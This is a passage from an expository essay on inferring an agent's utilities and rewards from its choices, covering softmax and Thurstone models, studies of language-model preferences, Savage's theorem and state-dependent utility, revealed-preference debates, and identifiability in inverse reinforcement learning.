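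The ambiguity is literal in a language model, because the model divides its score for each possible next word by a setting called the temperature, then draws a word by the softmax rule. If the answer is a single letter, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the logarithm of the odds without changing the scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this structure to interpret a model's probabilities as evidence of its utilities.

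Relative gaps are easier to find. Suppose an agent picks A over B 69% of the time, B over C 77% and A over C 88%. The log odds are about 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0. The first two add up to the third, as the softmax rule requires, and B lies 60% of the way from C to A. With u(C) set to 0 and u(A) to 1, the observer can infer that u(B) = 0.6 without offering any lotteries. But this value predicts the agent's choices between gambles only if the utilities in the softmax rule are also the ones the agent averages over lotteries. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't require that, so the observer has to test it.

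This method works best with a moderately unreliable agent. If an agent always picks the better option, its choices reveal its ranking but not the sizes of the utility gaps, because its choice rates are the same for large gaps and small ones. Small samples cause a similar problem. If an agent picks A ten times out of ten, the true rate could be 99.99%, but a rate of 75% would also produce ten in a row about one time in eighteen. With β = 1, those rates correspond to utility gaps of 9.2 and 1.1.

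The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a different model in 1927. Each time the agent compares two outcomes, it draws a momentary utility for each from a bell curve and picks the higher one. If outcome x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the draws are independent, then

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve draw falls below z. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten changes nothing, so the unit is as arbitrary as before.

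With equal variances, Thurstone's model and the softmax rule give nearly the same utilities when choice rates are moderate. From rates of 69% for A over B and 77% for B over C, both put u(B) at about 0.6. The results differ more when choices are nearly certain. If an agent picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 99.9% of the time, the utility gap between B and C is 3.1 times the gap between A and B under the softmax rule, but 2.4 times under Thurstone's model. If the variances can differ, the sizes are even less certain, because a rate of 69% may reflect a small gap with little noise or a large gap with a lot of noise.

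### "Utility Engineering"

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied Thurstone's model to language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, released in 2023 and 2024, which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer with one letter. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and asked most questions ten times.

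The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about every one. The researchers started with a random selection of pairs, fitted the utilities, and then concentrated on pairs with similar estimated utilities and outcomes that had been compared few times. Like the halving method, this focuses the questions where the answers are least predictable.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, preferences were cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

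The accuracy scores are better evidence for the order of the utilities than for their sizes. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched the outcome that the model chose more often. Any increasing transformation of the fitted utilities would give the same prediction for every pair, and so the same score.

Another of their tests does depend on the sizes of utilities. They fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The average discrepancy shrank as models grew. An observer needs this check before assuming that utility sizes inferred from choice frequencies also govern choices between gambles. The result makes the cardinal reading more plausible for larger models, though the discrepancy did not disappear.

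The most widely discussed results were exchange rates, which are the amounts of two goods that have the same utility. To calculate them, the researchers asked about different numbers N of each good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b for each one. According to the curves for OpenAI's GPT-4o, saving one life in Japan had the same utility as saving roughly ten in the United States.

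An exchange rate describes which quantities an agent values equally, so in principle a ranking of all the quantities is enough to determine it. But the estimate depends heavily on how steeply utility rises with N. If two curves have the same slope a and differ in height by d, the exchange rate is exp(d/a). A height difference of 0.69 gives a rate of 2 when the slope is 1 and a rate of 10 when the slope is 0.3. A tenfold rate may therefore reflect a strong preference between countries, or a weak one in a model whose utility barely rises from ten lives to a hundred.

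### Position and wording

The models' answers sometimes depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In either order, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as a way to express indifference when the model has to pick one option. They average the results from both orders, so these answers count as choosing each option 50% of the time. They found that this made held-out choices much easier to predict.

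The car example suggests that GPT-4o was close to indifferent at $3,000. But averaging can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model follows the softmax rule with β = 1, its utility for X is 0.5 higher than for Y, and the option listed first gets a bonus of 3. It picks X 97% of the time when X comes first and 8% of the time when Y does. The average is 52%, which still puts X ahead but implies a utility gap of about 0.09, roughly a fifth of the true gap.

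*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that the choices of Anthropic's Opus model were almost evenly balanced on eight questions of taste, such as café names and melodies. Without a separate check for position, this could have meant either that the model was indifferent or that it always picked the same position. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a model that is indifferent and has no position bias should give each label half of the probability. An observer who can read the probabilities can check this with the options in only one order.

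Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, grammar, question wording and option labels, and placed the questions inside long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across these variations. Correlation is a sensible measure because it doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utilities. But when the outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid impact, the extremes can keep the correlation high even if many outcomes with similar utilities switch order.

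Later work on other questions found larger shifts in models' answers. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, translating 18 dilemmas into English shifted the choice probabilities of eight models by about 0.20 on average and reversed between two and six choices. Under the softmax rule, a shift from 50% to 70% changes β times the utility gap from 0 to 0.85, while a 73% choice rate corresponds to about 1. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changed with its deployment context. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options at ten time horizons. Most models gave almost the same answers at the study's anchor horizons when the labels changed, but several model families were less stable at the horizons in between. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan,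 2025) raises the same concern about surveys of models' cultural values and shows that a narrow choice of experiments can give an incomplete picture.

### Several rankings in one model

In softmax and Thurstone models, answers vary because of noise around a single set of utilities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The language models compared every pair of items within four sets of 50: jokes, people to sacrifice in dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and isotope half-lives.

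If the noise has the same distribution for every item, choice rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. When A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate at least as high as both of those rates. The rates of 69%, 77% and 88% above satisfy this condition. In nearly all cases, the models violated it by more than sampling error could explain, and significant violations remained when the wording and order of the options were held fixed.

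Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, which allows some violations, so this test doesn't strictly refute their model. But one of the examples is harder to explain with their model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In Thurstone's model, the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time, whatever the variances, so majority choices can't form a circle. Such circles were rare in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, probably in part because the outcomes in the study differed so much that most sets of three had an obvious order.

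Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws one of them at random for each answer. Such a mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. If they are right, the rate at which a model chooses X over Y, say 73%, may not measure a gap in utility. The model might strongly prefer X under a ranking that it uses 73% of the time, and strongly prefer Y under another.

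It is less clear that the rankings represent different values. The mixture fitted to OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, had the equivalent of nearly five rankings of cities by population, although only one such ranking is correct. Some of these rankings are more likely to be patterns of error than different values. In tests on artificial data, the fitting method also became less reliable when it had to recover five rankings.

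### Utilities and effort

For people, effort is another indication of a utility's size. Someone who would walk ten miles for A but only one mile for B probably cares more about A. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a similar indication in seven newer language models. They first fitted Thurstone utilities to each model's choices in four domains. These utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

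The quality of the models' work did not detectably differ between outcomes that were far apart in their choices. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The models were able to do better work, because judges preferred the version written with a direct appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. Stated consequences also affected the work in some cases, making it worse when winning would fund something harmful.

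## How beliefs and descriptions of outcomes change the inference

So far, the observer has known the probabilities the agent assigns to each option's outcomes. Outside a laboratory, usually nobody states these probabilities, so the observer has to infer both what the agent believes and what it wants from the same choices.

Suppose an agent can have a prize if it rains tomorrow or the same prize if it stays dry, and it picks the prize if it rains. Write p for the probability it gives to rain, and u(R) and u(D) for how much the prize adds to its utility in rain and in dry weather. The choice shows that

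p·u(R) ≥ (1 − p)·u(D)

If the prize is worth the same in any weather, assigning rain a probability above 1/2 explains the choice. But the prize might be an umbrella that is worth three times as much to the agent when it rains. An agent that gives rain a probability of only 1/3 would then make the same choice, because 1/3 × 3 is more than 2/3 × 1.

Observing more bets doesn't necessarily separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose an agent gives rain a 1/3 chance, and rain triples the value of every prize to it. It then weighs rain against dry weather in the ratio 3 × 1/3 to 2/3, or 3 to 2. An agent that gives rain a 60% chance and values prizes equally in any weather uses the same ratio, so the two agents agree about every bet on the weather.

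The two agents still make the same choices after they see new evidence. Suppose both see a barometer reading that is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. The agent that started at a 60% chance of rain now considers rain three times as likely as dry weather. The other now considers them equally likely but still values prizes three times as much in rain, so both agents give a prize in rain three times the weight of the same prize in dry weather.

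### Savage's theorem

Savage's 1954 theorem jointly derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices. The agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. For example, one act gives the agent an umbrella if it rains and nothing otherwise.

The observer finds the agent's beliefs first. If the agent prefers $100 if it rains to $100 if it stays dry, the observer concludes that the agent considers rain more likely. To measure this belief, the observer can compare rain with ten tosses of a coin, which have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the agent is indifferent between bets on any two sequences. If it prefers a bet on rain to a bet on a set of 614 sequences, but prefers a bet on a set of 615 to a bet on rain, its probability of rain is between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 60%. Once the observer knows the probabilities, it can treat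 every act as a lottery and infer the agent's utilities from its choices between lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern described.

According to *Context-dependent Utilities*, preferences that satisfy Savage's postulates determine a unique probability for every event and a utility function that is unique up to a linear transformation. The two postulates most relevant here require that the agent's ranking of two outcomes not depend on the state in which it receives them, and that its preference between bets on two events not depend on the prize (Savage's P4).

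Checking an agent's choices against P4 can reveal some cases in which the weather affects the value of a prize. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 1/3, values an umbrella three times as much in rain, and values money equally in any weather. It would rather bet on rain to win an umbrella, but on dry weather to win $100. If both prizes had constant values, no single belief about rain would explain both choices, so the observer learns that the value of at least one prize depends on the weather. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) shows that allowing for such dependence amounts to dropping P4 from Savage's system.

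### State-dependent utility

But if the weather changes the value of every prize in the same proportion, the agent satisfies all of Savage's postulates, so testing P4 can't reveal the dependence. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane analysed this problem in 1990. Given any probabilities and utilities that fit an agent's choices, we can pick a positive number c for each state, multiply the state's probability by c, divide all utilities in that state by c, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. This changes every product of probability and utility by the same factor, so the new numbers fit every choice that the old ones did.

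Savage's postulates require the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, but they don't guarantee that an outcome matters as much in one state as in another. His probabilities are therefore unique only if we also assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state.

The assumption can also lead to conflicting probabilities when the unit of account changes. Suppose a crown will be worth $1 if the government wins an election and 50 cents if it loses. An agent is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if the government wins and one that pays $100 if it loses, and the stakes are small enough that utility rises in proportion to money. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same utility either way infers that the agent gives each result a 50% chance. But in crowns, the first bet pays 100 and the second pays 200. An observer who assumes that a crown has the same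 utility either way predicts the same choices as the first observer, but infers that the agent considers a win twice as likely as a loss, with a probability of 2/3.

The case is even starker when an agent doesn't care at all what it gets in some state. Someone who is certain of surviving the year will pay nothing for a prize that arrives only if they die, and so will someone who expects to die but doesn't care what happens to their property afterwards.

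Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that the probabilities are not unique when utility depends on events, and offer a reason from economic theory for selecting one set. That makes the split between belief and value a convention, at least as far as choices go, though it is less clear whether it is only a convention. According to *Realism and representations in decision theory*, descriptions of an agent that imply the same preferences are not always psychologically equivalent. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and someone who gives it a 33% chance seem to be in different states of mind, even if they bet identically. An observer needs evidence other than their bets to tell them apart.

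### When the observer knows the probabilities

An observer who knows an agent's probabilities from another source can use the agent's choices to infer how much it has at stake in each state. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study this problem for yes-or-no decisions in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* and call it inverse decision theory. One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to treat each patient for a heart attack.

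Each of the four combinations of decision and truth has its own loss, but Laidlaw and Russell show that the decisions depend on these losses only through a single number, c. Treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack has a loss of c, and failing to treat one who is has a loss of 1 − c. If the evidence gives a patient a probability q of having a heart attack, the expected loss is (1 − q)·c with treatment and q·(1 − c) without it. A doctor who minimises expected loss therefore treats when q is at least c. If her threshold for treatment is a 10% risk, c is 0.1, and she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

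Suppose that a perfect test tells the doctor who is having a heart attack. Every q is then 0 or 1, and the doctor treats exactly the right patients whatever her c is. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c from such decisions, however many the observer sees. Decisions made under uncertainty can reveal c, because the observer can look for the risk at which the doctor starts to treat.

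The number of decisions needed depends on how many patients are near that threshold. To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (d·ε)

decisions, where d is roughly the density of patients around the threshold. If the patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then d is 1, and 369 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.01 with 95% probability. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, it takes about 3,700. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better than this formula by more than a constant factor.

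The result extends to doctors who ignore some of the evidence. If a doctor uses only blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, the observer can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements and find the threshold as before. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the proof needs an additional technical condition, and halving the error can take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. But if the observer knows only that the doctor's expected cost is close to the lowest possible, even an unlimited number of decisions doesn't identify c.

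These results assume that the observer knows how the evidence relates to the truth and that the doctor judges it correctly, apart from any measurements she ignores. Suppose a doctor believes every small risk is twice its true size and considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment. Her c is 0.2, so she treats when she believes the risk is at least 20%, which means the true risk is at least 10%. The observer would wrongly conclude that her c is 0.1. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance to test whether a doctor treats them unfairly. A difference might mean she cares less about one group, but it could also mean she misjudges that group's risk.

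### Mistakes about the options

Agents can also be wrong about what they are choosing. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to revealed preference theory on these grounds. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, illustrates the objection with someone who prefers apples to bananas but takes the banana because she falsely believes the apple is made of wax. An observer who ignores this belief will conclude that she prefers bananas.

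Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, uses an example from Francesco Guala in which two people choose the same pizzeria despite having opposite preferences. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio, but goes to Bella Napoli because he falsely believes that Vesuvio is closed. Asking the two men what they believe would help, but interpreting their answers requires an assumption about what they want. Hausman points out that if Amy says "I believe that P", an observer can conclude that she believes it only by assuming that she aims to tell the truth.

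Schwarz replies that expected utility theory already accounts for such beliefs, because it treats options as gambles. Taking the fruit that looks like an apple gives the agent an apple in some states and a piece of wax in others. If an apple has a utility of 1, a banana 0.6 and a wax apple 0, the agent takes the banana once she thinks the probability of wax is above 40%. Unlike a simple division into believing and not believing, this also covers someone who only suspects that the apple is wax.

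The reply saves the theory, but it leaves the observer with the same difficulty as the bet on rain. The agent might take the banana because she likes bananas or because she suspects the apple is wax. Schwarz also thinks that Hausman has found a real, related problem. To represent an act as a gamble, the observer must describe it in a way that makes sense in every state. "Taking an apple" fails because it rules out the state in which the apple is wax, while "taking the thing that looks like an apple" works. Without such a description, the observer could credit the agent with a gamble that nobody offered, such as one that yields an apple if the fruit is real and a banana if it is wax. For some states there may be no suitable description. If the agent gives a small probability to her arms having just become paralysed, it is hard to say what act she could still perform in that state.

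Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must take account of beliefs when they describe an agent's options, but argues that this "limited mentalism" is compatible with treating preferences as patterns of choice. As Beck explains, Thoma requires the description of an option to be consistent with what the agent believes about it and to include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the agent's choice. If Tony goes to the restaurant Bella Napoli believing that Vesuvio is closed, the option he chose is "Bella Napoli when Vesuvio is closed", so his choice doesn't show that he likes Bella Napoli better.

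Schwarz considers the first condition unclear. Suppose someone knows that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but mixes them up and takes the petrol. Describing her options as "taking the water" and "taking the petrol" seems consistent with her beliefs, yet it implies that she prefers petrol. Beck objects that the second condition reintroduces preferences, because a feature changes what an agent chooses only if the agent cares about it. Hausman adds that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice on Thoma's account, and that their behaviour alone doesn't show what each chose.

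Thoma may still be right about what economists should mean by "preference", but she grants the main point for an observer of an unfamiliar agent, which is that the choices are not enough without the beliefs. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers a different objection, that revealed preferences cannot explain choices. She argues that this objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. Even if she is right, the observer still has to find out what Tony believed about Vesuvio.

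### Menus and fine descriptions

Agents with accurate beliefs can still appear to contradict themselves if the observer describes the outcomes too coarsely. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a bowl but takes an apple when there are two. An observer who records the outcomes as "an apple" and "nothing" concludes that the guest prefers each to the other. The contradiction disappears if the observer treats taking the last apple as a different outcome from taking an apple and leaving one.

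The menu can also change what an agent believes. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Tea is available both times, but the guest learns something about the host from the second offer and so expects a different outcome from staying for tea.

The philosopher John Broome discusses a case in which describing the outcomes in more detail removes a circle of preferences. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because heights frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home because he would feel like a coward if he turned it down. If staying at home after refusing a mountaineering trip is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing a trip to Rome, Maurice's preferences no longer form a circle.

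The same method can make any choices consistent. Suppose the observer treats each of ten outcomes as a different outcome depending on which alternative it is paired with. There are then 90 outcomes, and each appears in only one of the 45 pairs, so the choices cannot contradict each other, even if the agent tossed a coin each time. But the observer can no longer use choices from some pairs to predict the choice from another, even after seeing 44 of the 45. With the original ten outcomes, 22 comparisons could be enough to rank them all.

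Schwarz considers the extreme case. Someone who picked an apple over a banana might prefer taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris, or taking whatever is on the left. If the observer allows for everything an agent might care about, no option ever appears in two different choices, and the method fails.

### Which distinctions to allow

Economists usually avoid this problem by limiting what agents can care about. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that in consumer theory people choose only between bundles of goods and services, although real people also care about elections and hurricanes. The restriction makes predictions possible, but Schwarz objects that it often misrepresents what people value. He says he knows of no good solution.

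Broome proposes that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice has a reason to care about what he turned down, because turning it down could be cowardly, so the distinction counts. Being on the left is normally no reason to prefer a piece of fruit, so outcomes that differ only in the fruit's position count as the same. This rule rules out arbitrary descriptions of outcomes, but the observer has to know which preferences are rational before inferring any. That may be feasible when observing people, whose reasons are familiar, but it is much harder when the agent's goals are entirely unknown.

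Other philosophers use the agent's own preferences to decide how to describe outcomes. Beck cites Roberto Fumagalli's proposal that a feature belongs in the description if the agent's preferences can be shown to track it. Hausman would refine descriptions as needed. In an example from Thoma, someone usually drinks coffee but drinks tea before an important meeting to stay calm. Hausman would distinguish the mornings when nerves matter from those when they don't, and accept that another exception, such as a sore throat, may come up later. He treats the assumption that preferences don't depend on context as an idealisation that works when the differences left out of the description don't affect the choice.

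An observer can test such a refinement by using it to predict new choices. "Never takes the last one" applies to cake and chairs as well as apples. If it correctly predicts the guest's next 20 choices between two options, the observer has good evidence that the guest cares about not taking the last one, since coin tosses would match all 20 predictions only about once in a million tries. A label such as "the apple when the alternative was a banana on Monday" applies to only one choice, so it can't be tested this way. The observer also can't dismiss every effect of context as a mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues that it is fundamentally misconceived to attribute context-dependent choices to errors of reasoning.

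Even a well-supported refinement of the outcomes creates some comparisons that nobody can offer as choices. Maurice may prefer staying at home after refusing Rome to staying at home after refusing the mountains, but he can never choose between the two, because offering him both would create a different menu. Similarly, someone who always declines a birthday party when asked might most like a party that friends throw without asking.

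Savage's method has the same problem. To measure how likely the agent thinks rain is, the observer needs a prize that the agent can receive in either weather. The observer could remove the ambiguity about the umbrella by treating "an umbrella in the rain" and "an umbrella in dry weather" as two outcomes, each with its own utility. But then neither outcome could be that prize, because no bet can deliver an umbrella in the rain on a dry day.

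## Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

In the choices discussed so far, each option led directly to its outcomes. Most acts change what the agent can do next, so an agent may choose an act for its own sake or for what it makes possible later. Take an agent with a seed that it can eat or plant. If it plants the seed, it may want the fruit, or it may just like planting.

### Markov decision processes

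Computer scientists usually model such situations as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so earlier history doesn't matter. The agent's utility for a whole history is the discounted sum of its rewards:

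r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The example of the seed has three states: the start, the garden and the end. Eating the seed gives a reward of 3 and leads to the end. Planting it gives a reward of 0 and leads to the garden, where the agent can only harvest the fruit, which gives a reward of 5 and leads to the end. If γ is 0.9, planting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than 3, so the agent plants the seed.

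In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and usually γ, sees the agent's policy, and looks for a reward function that explains it. An agent with a reward of 4.5 for planting and none for harvesting would also plant the seed, so this policy alone doesn't show whether the agent wants to plant or to harvest.

### Ng and Russell's condition

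Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards make a policy optimal when rewards depend only on the state. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The terms have these meanings:

- R is a list with the reward of each state.
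- P_a is a table of transition probabilities. The row for state s gives the chance of each next state if the agent takes action a in s. P_π is the same kind of table for the actions that the policy picks.
- (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, where I is the identity matrix. It gives the expected number of visits to each state from each starting state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying it by R gives the value of each state, which is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on.

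The whole left side compares, in each state, following the policy with taking action a once and then returning to the policy. The condition requires that no such departure leads to a better next state on average. Longer departures can't help either, because the agent can drop the last departure from any longer plan without doing worse, then the one before it, until only the original policy is left. Discounting makes departures in the distant future negligible.

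For example, an agent can move to room x or room y at every step, and always moves to x. The value of x is R(x)/(1 − γ), and the value of y is R(y) plus γ times the value of x. The first value exceeds the second by R(x) − R(y), so Ng and Russell's condition reduces to R(x) ≥ R(y). The agent's behaviour shows only that it likes x at least as much as y, however long the observer watches.

If every state has the same reward, whether zero or not, all states have the same value. The left side is then zero, and the condition holds for any policy in any environment. So an observer can never rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, as was already true of choices between lotteries.

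Ng and Russell suggest choosing, from the remaining reward functions, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. A penalty on large rewards can be added. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a small penalty leads this method to give x a reward of 1 and y a reward of −1. With a large enough penalty, it gives both rooms zero. Neither answer is evidence about the agent, because it would behave the same way if it barely preferred x.

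### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a large family of changes to the rewards that never affect which policies are optimal. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and replace the rewards R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over a history that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

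[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. All histories that begin in s₀ therefore lose the same amount and keep their order. If the process can end, the potential of the final state must be zero, because otherwise a remainder would be left that depends on when the agent finishes.

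Suppose an agent can go left from a start state for a reward of 0 or right for a reward of 1, and the process then ends. With Φ(start) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the rewards become −5 and −4. Going right is still better by 1, so the agent makes the same choice. But an observer who inferred −5 and −4 might wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes both directions.

In the seed example, a potential of 5 for the garden and 0 elsewhere raises the reward for moving from the start to the garden from 0 to 4.5 and lowers the reward for harvesting from 5 to 0. Shaping can therefore move a reward from a goal to a step towards that goal.

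Adding the same constant c to every reward is also potential shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, but only if the process never ends. In the seed example, subtracting 2 from each reward makes eating worth 1 and planting worth −2 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.7. The agent now eats, because planting takes one more step and each step now earns 2 less.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward outside this family changes the optimal policy in some environment. For example, an agent given a bonus for entering a room could collect it repeatedly by walking in and out, whereas with potential shaping it would lose the bonus each time it left. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that potential shaping remains the only addition guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, even given certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions. The paper compares potential shaping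 to potentials in physics. Height is a familiar example, since the height gained between two points is the same by every route.

### What different kinds of data leave open

An observer who studies an agent in one known environment faces more ambiguity than this, because a change to the rewards only has to preserve behaviour in that environment to go undetected. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out, for various kinds of data, which changes remain undetectable even with an unlimited amount.

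Many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. To construct one, the observer can choose any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state. Each optimal action must then have an expected reward of Ψ(s) minus γ times the average Ψ of the next state, and every other action can have any reward lower than this formula gives for that action. In the choice between left and right, the reward for going right could be 100, or the reward for going left could be −7.

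An agent that follows the softmax rule reveals more, because its choice rates depend on how much better one action is than another. If the observer knows the reliability β, only two kinds of change to the rewards remain undetectable: potential shaping and redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for different next states but keeps their average the same for each state and action. This holds both for a softmax agent that evaluates actions as if it would choose perfectly afterwards and for one that maximises its rewards plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

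The observer could also ask someone to compare complete or partial trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The table lists what remains undetermined about the rewards in each case, assuming that β is known wherever the softmax rule applies.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the rewards that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that includes all tied actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
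| A softmax policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Softmax comparisons of fragments | Changes to the rewards for impossible transitions |
| Softmax comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and changes to the rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same changes, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
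| Noise-free comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and changes to the rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero |

Softmax comparisons of fragments can reveal the reward for each step because a fragment can be a single step or empty, and an empty fragment has a total reward of 0. If someone with β = 1 prefers a step to the empty fragment 73% of the time, the reward for that step is about 1. This inference requires the noise to follow the softmax rule exactly.

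If the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, most of these ambiguities are harmless. Skalse and colleagues identify noise-free comparisons as an exception when outcomes depend on chance, because a ranking alone doesn't determine every choice between gambles.

### When the world changes

Observers often want to predict what an agent will do when its circumstances change. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this aim to a 1976 critique by the economist Robert Lucas. He warned that people's best decision rules change with the conditions they face, so a model that only describes the old rules may fail under a new policy.

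Suppose half of all planted seeds now rot, which ends the process without a harvest. Planting is then worth only 2.25 to the agent that wants the fruit, so it eats the seed for a reward of 3. An agent that gets 4.5 for reaching the garden does the same, because it reaches the garden only half the time. These two reward functions differ by potential shaping, which still doesn't change the best choice because the potentials cancel whatever the transition probabilities are.

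But the potentials cancel only if the discount factor stays the same. If every seed sprouts but γ falls to 0.5, planting is worth 2.5 to the agent that wants the fruit, so it eats. The other agent still gets 4.5 as soon as it reaches the garden, so it plants.

A third agent might get 4.5 for planting, whether or not the seed sprouts. While every seed sprouted, no behaviour could distinguish this agent from the one that wants to reach the garden. Once half the seeds rot, the third agent still plants, while the one that wants to reach the garden eats. Their reward functions differ by redistribution, differing only in the reward for planting a seed that rots, and originally no seed could rot.

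Redistribution can also involve transitions that the observer has seen many times. Suppose an action succeeds half the time and has an average reward of 2. The rewards might be 4 for success and 0 for failure, or the other way round. If the success rate rises to 90%, the average becomes 3.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. More extreme rewards, such as 124.5 for success and −120.5 for failure, also average 2 at first, but average 100 after the change.

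Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for data that depend on the rewards only through the expected values of actions, as policies do. Whatever expected rewards we assign to the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ in the new environment, some reward function fits the old data and produces exactly those expected rewards in the new environment.

Assumptions about the rewards can narrow the possibilities. If the rewards for success and failure both lie between 0 and 4, the new average must be between 0.4 and 3.6. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, they can't be redistributed. The observer still can't tell from the original environment whether the agent wants the fruit or likes planting, but can find out by watching the agent when some seeds rot.

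### Chosen experiments

Amin and Singh study what an observer can learn by choosing the environments in which an agent acts. They assume that the agent acts optimally, that its rewards depend only on the state, and that the process never ends. As with utilities over lotteries, no experiment can determine the scale or zero point of these rewards. They call this representational unidentifiability, and use the term experimental unidentifiability for ambiguity that other environments could remove.

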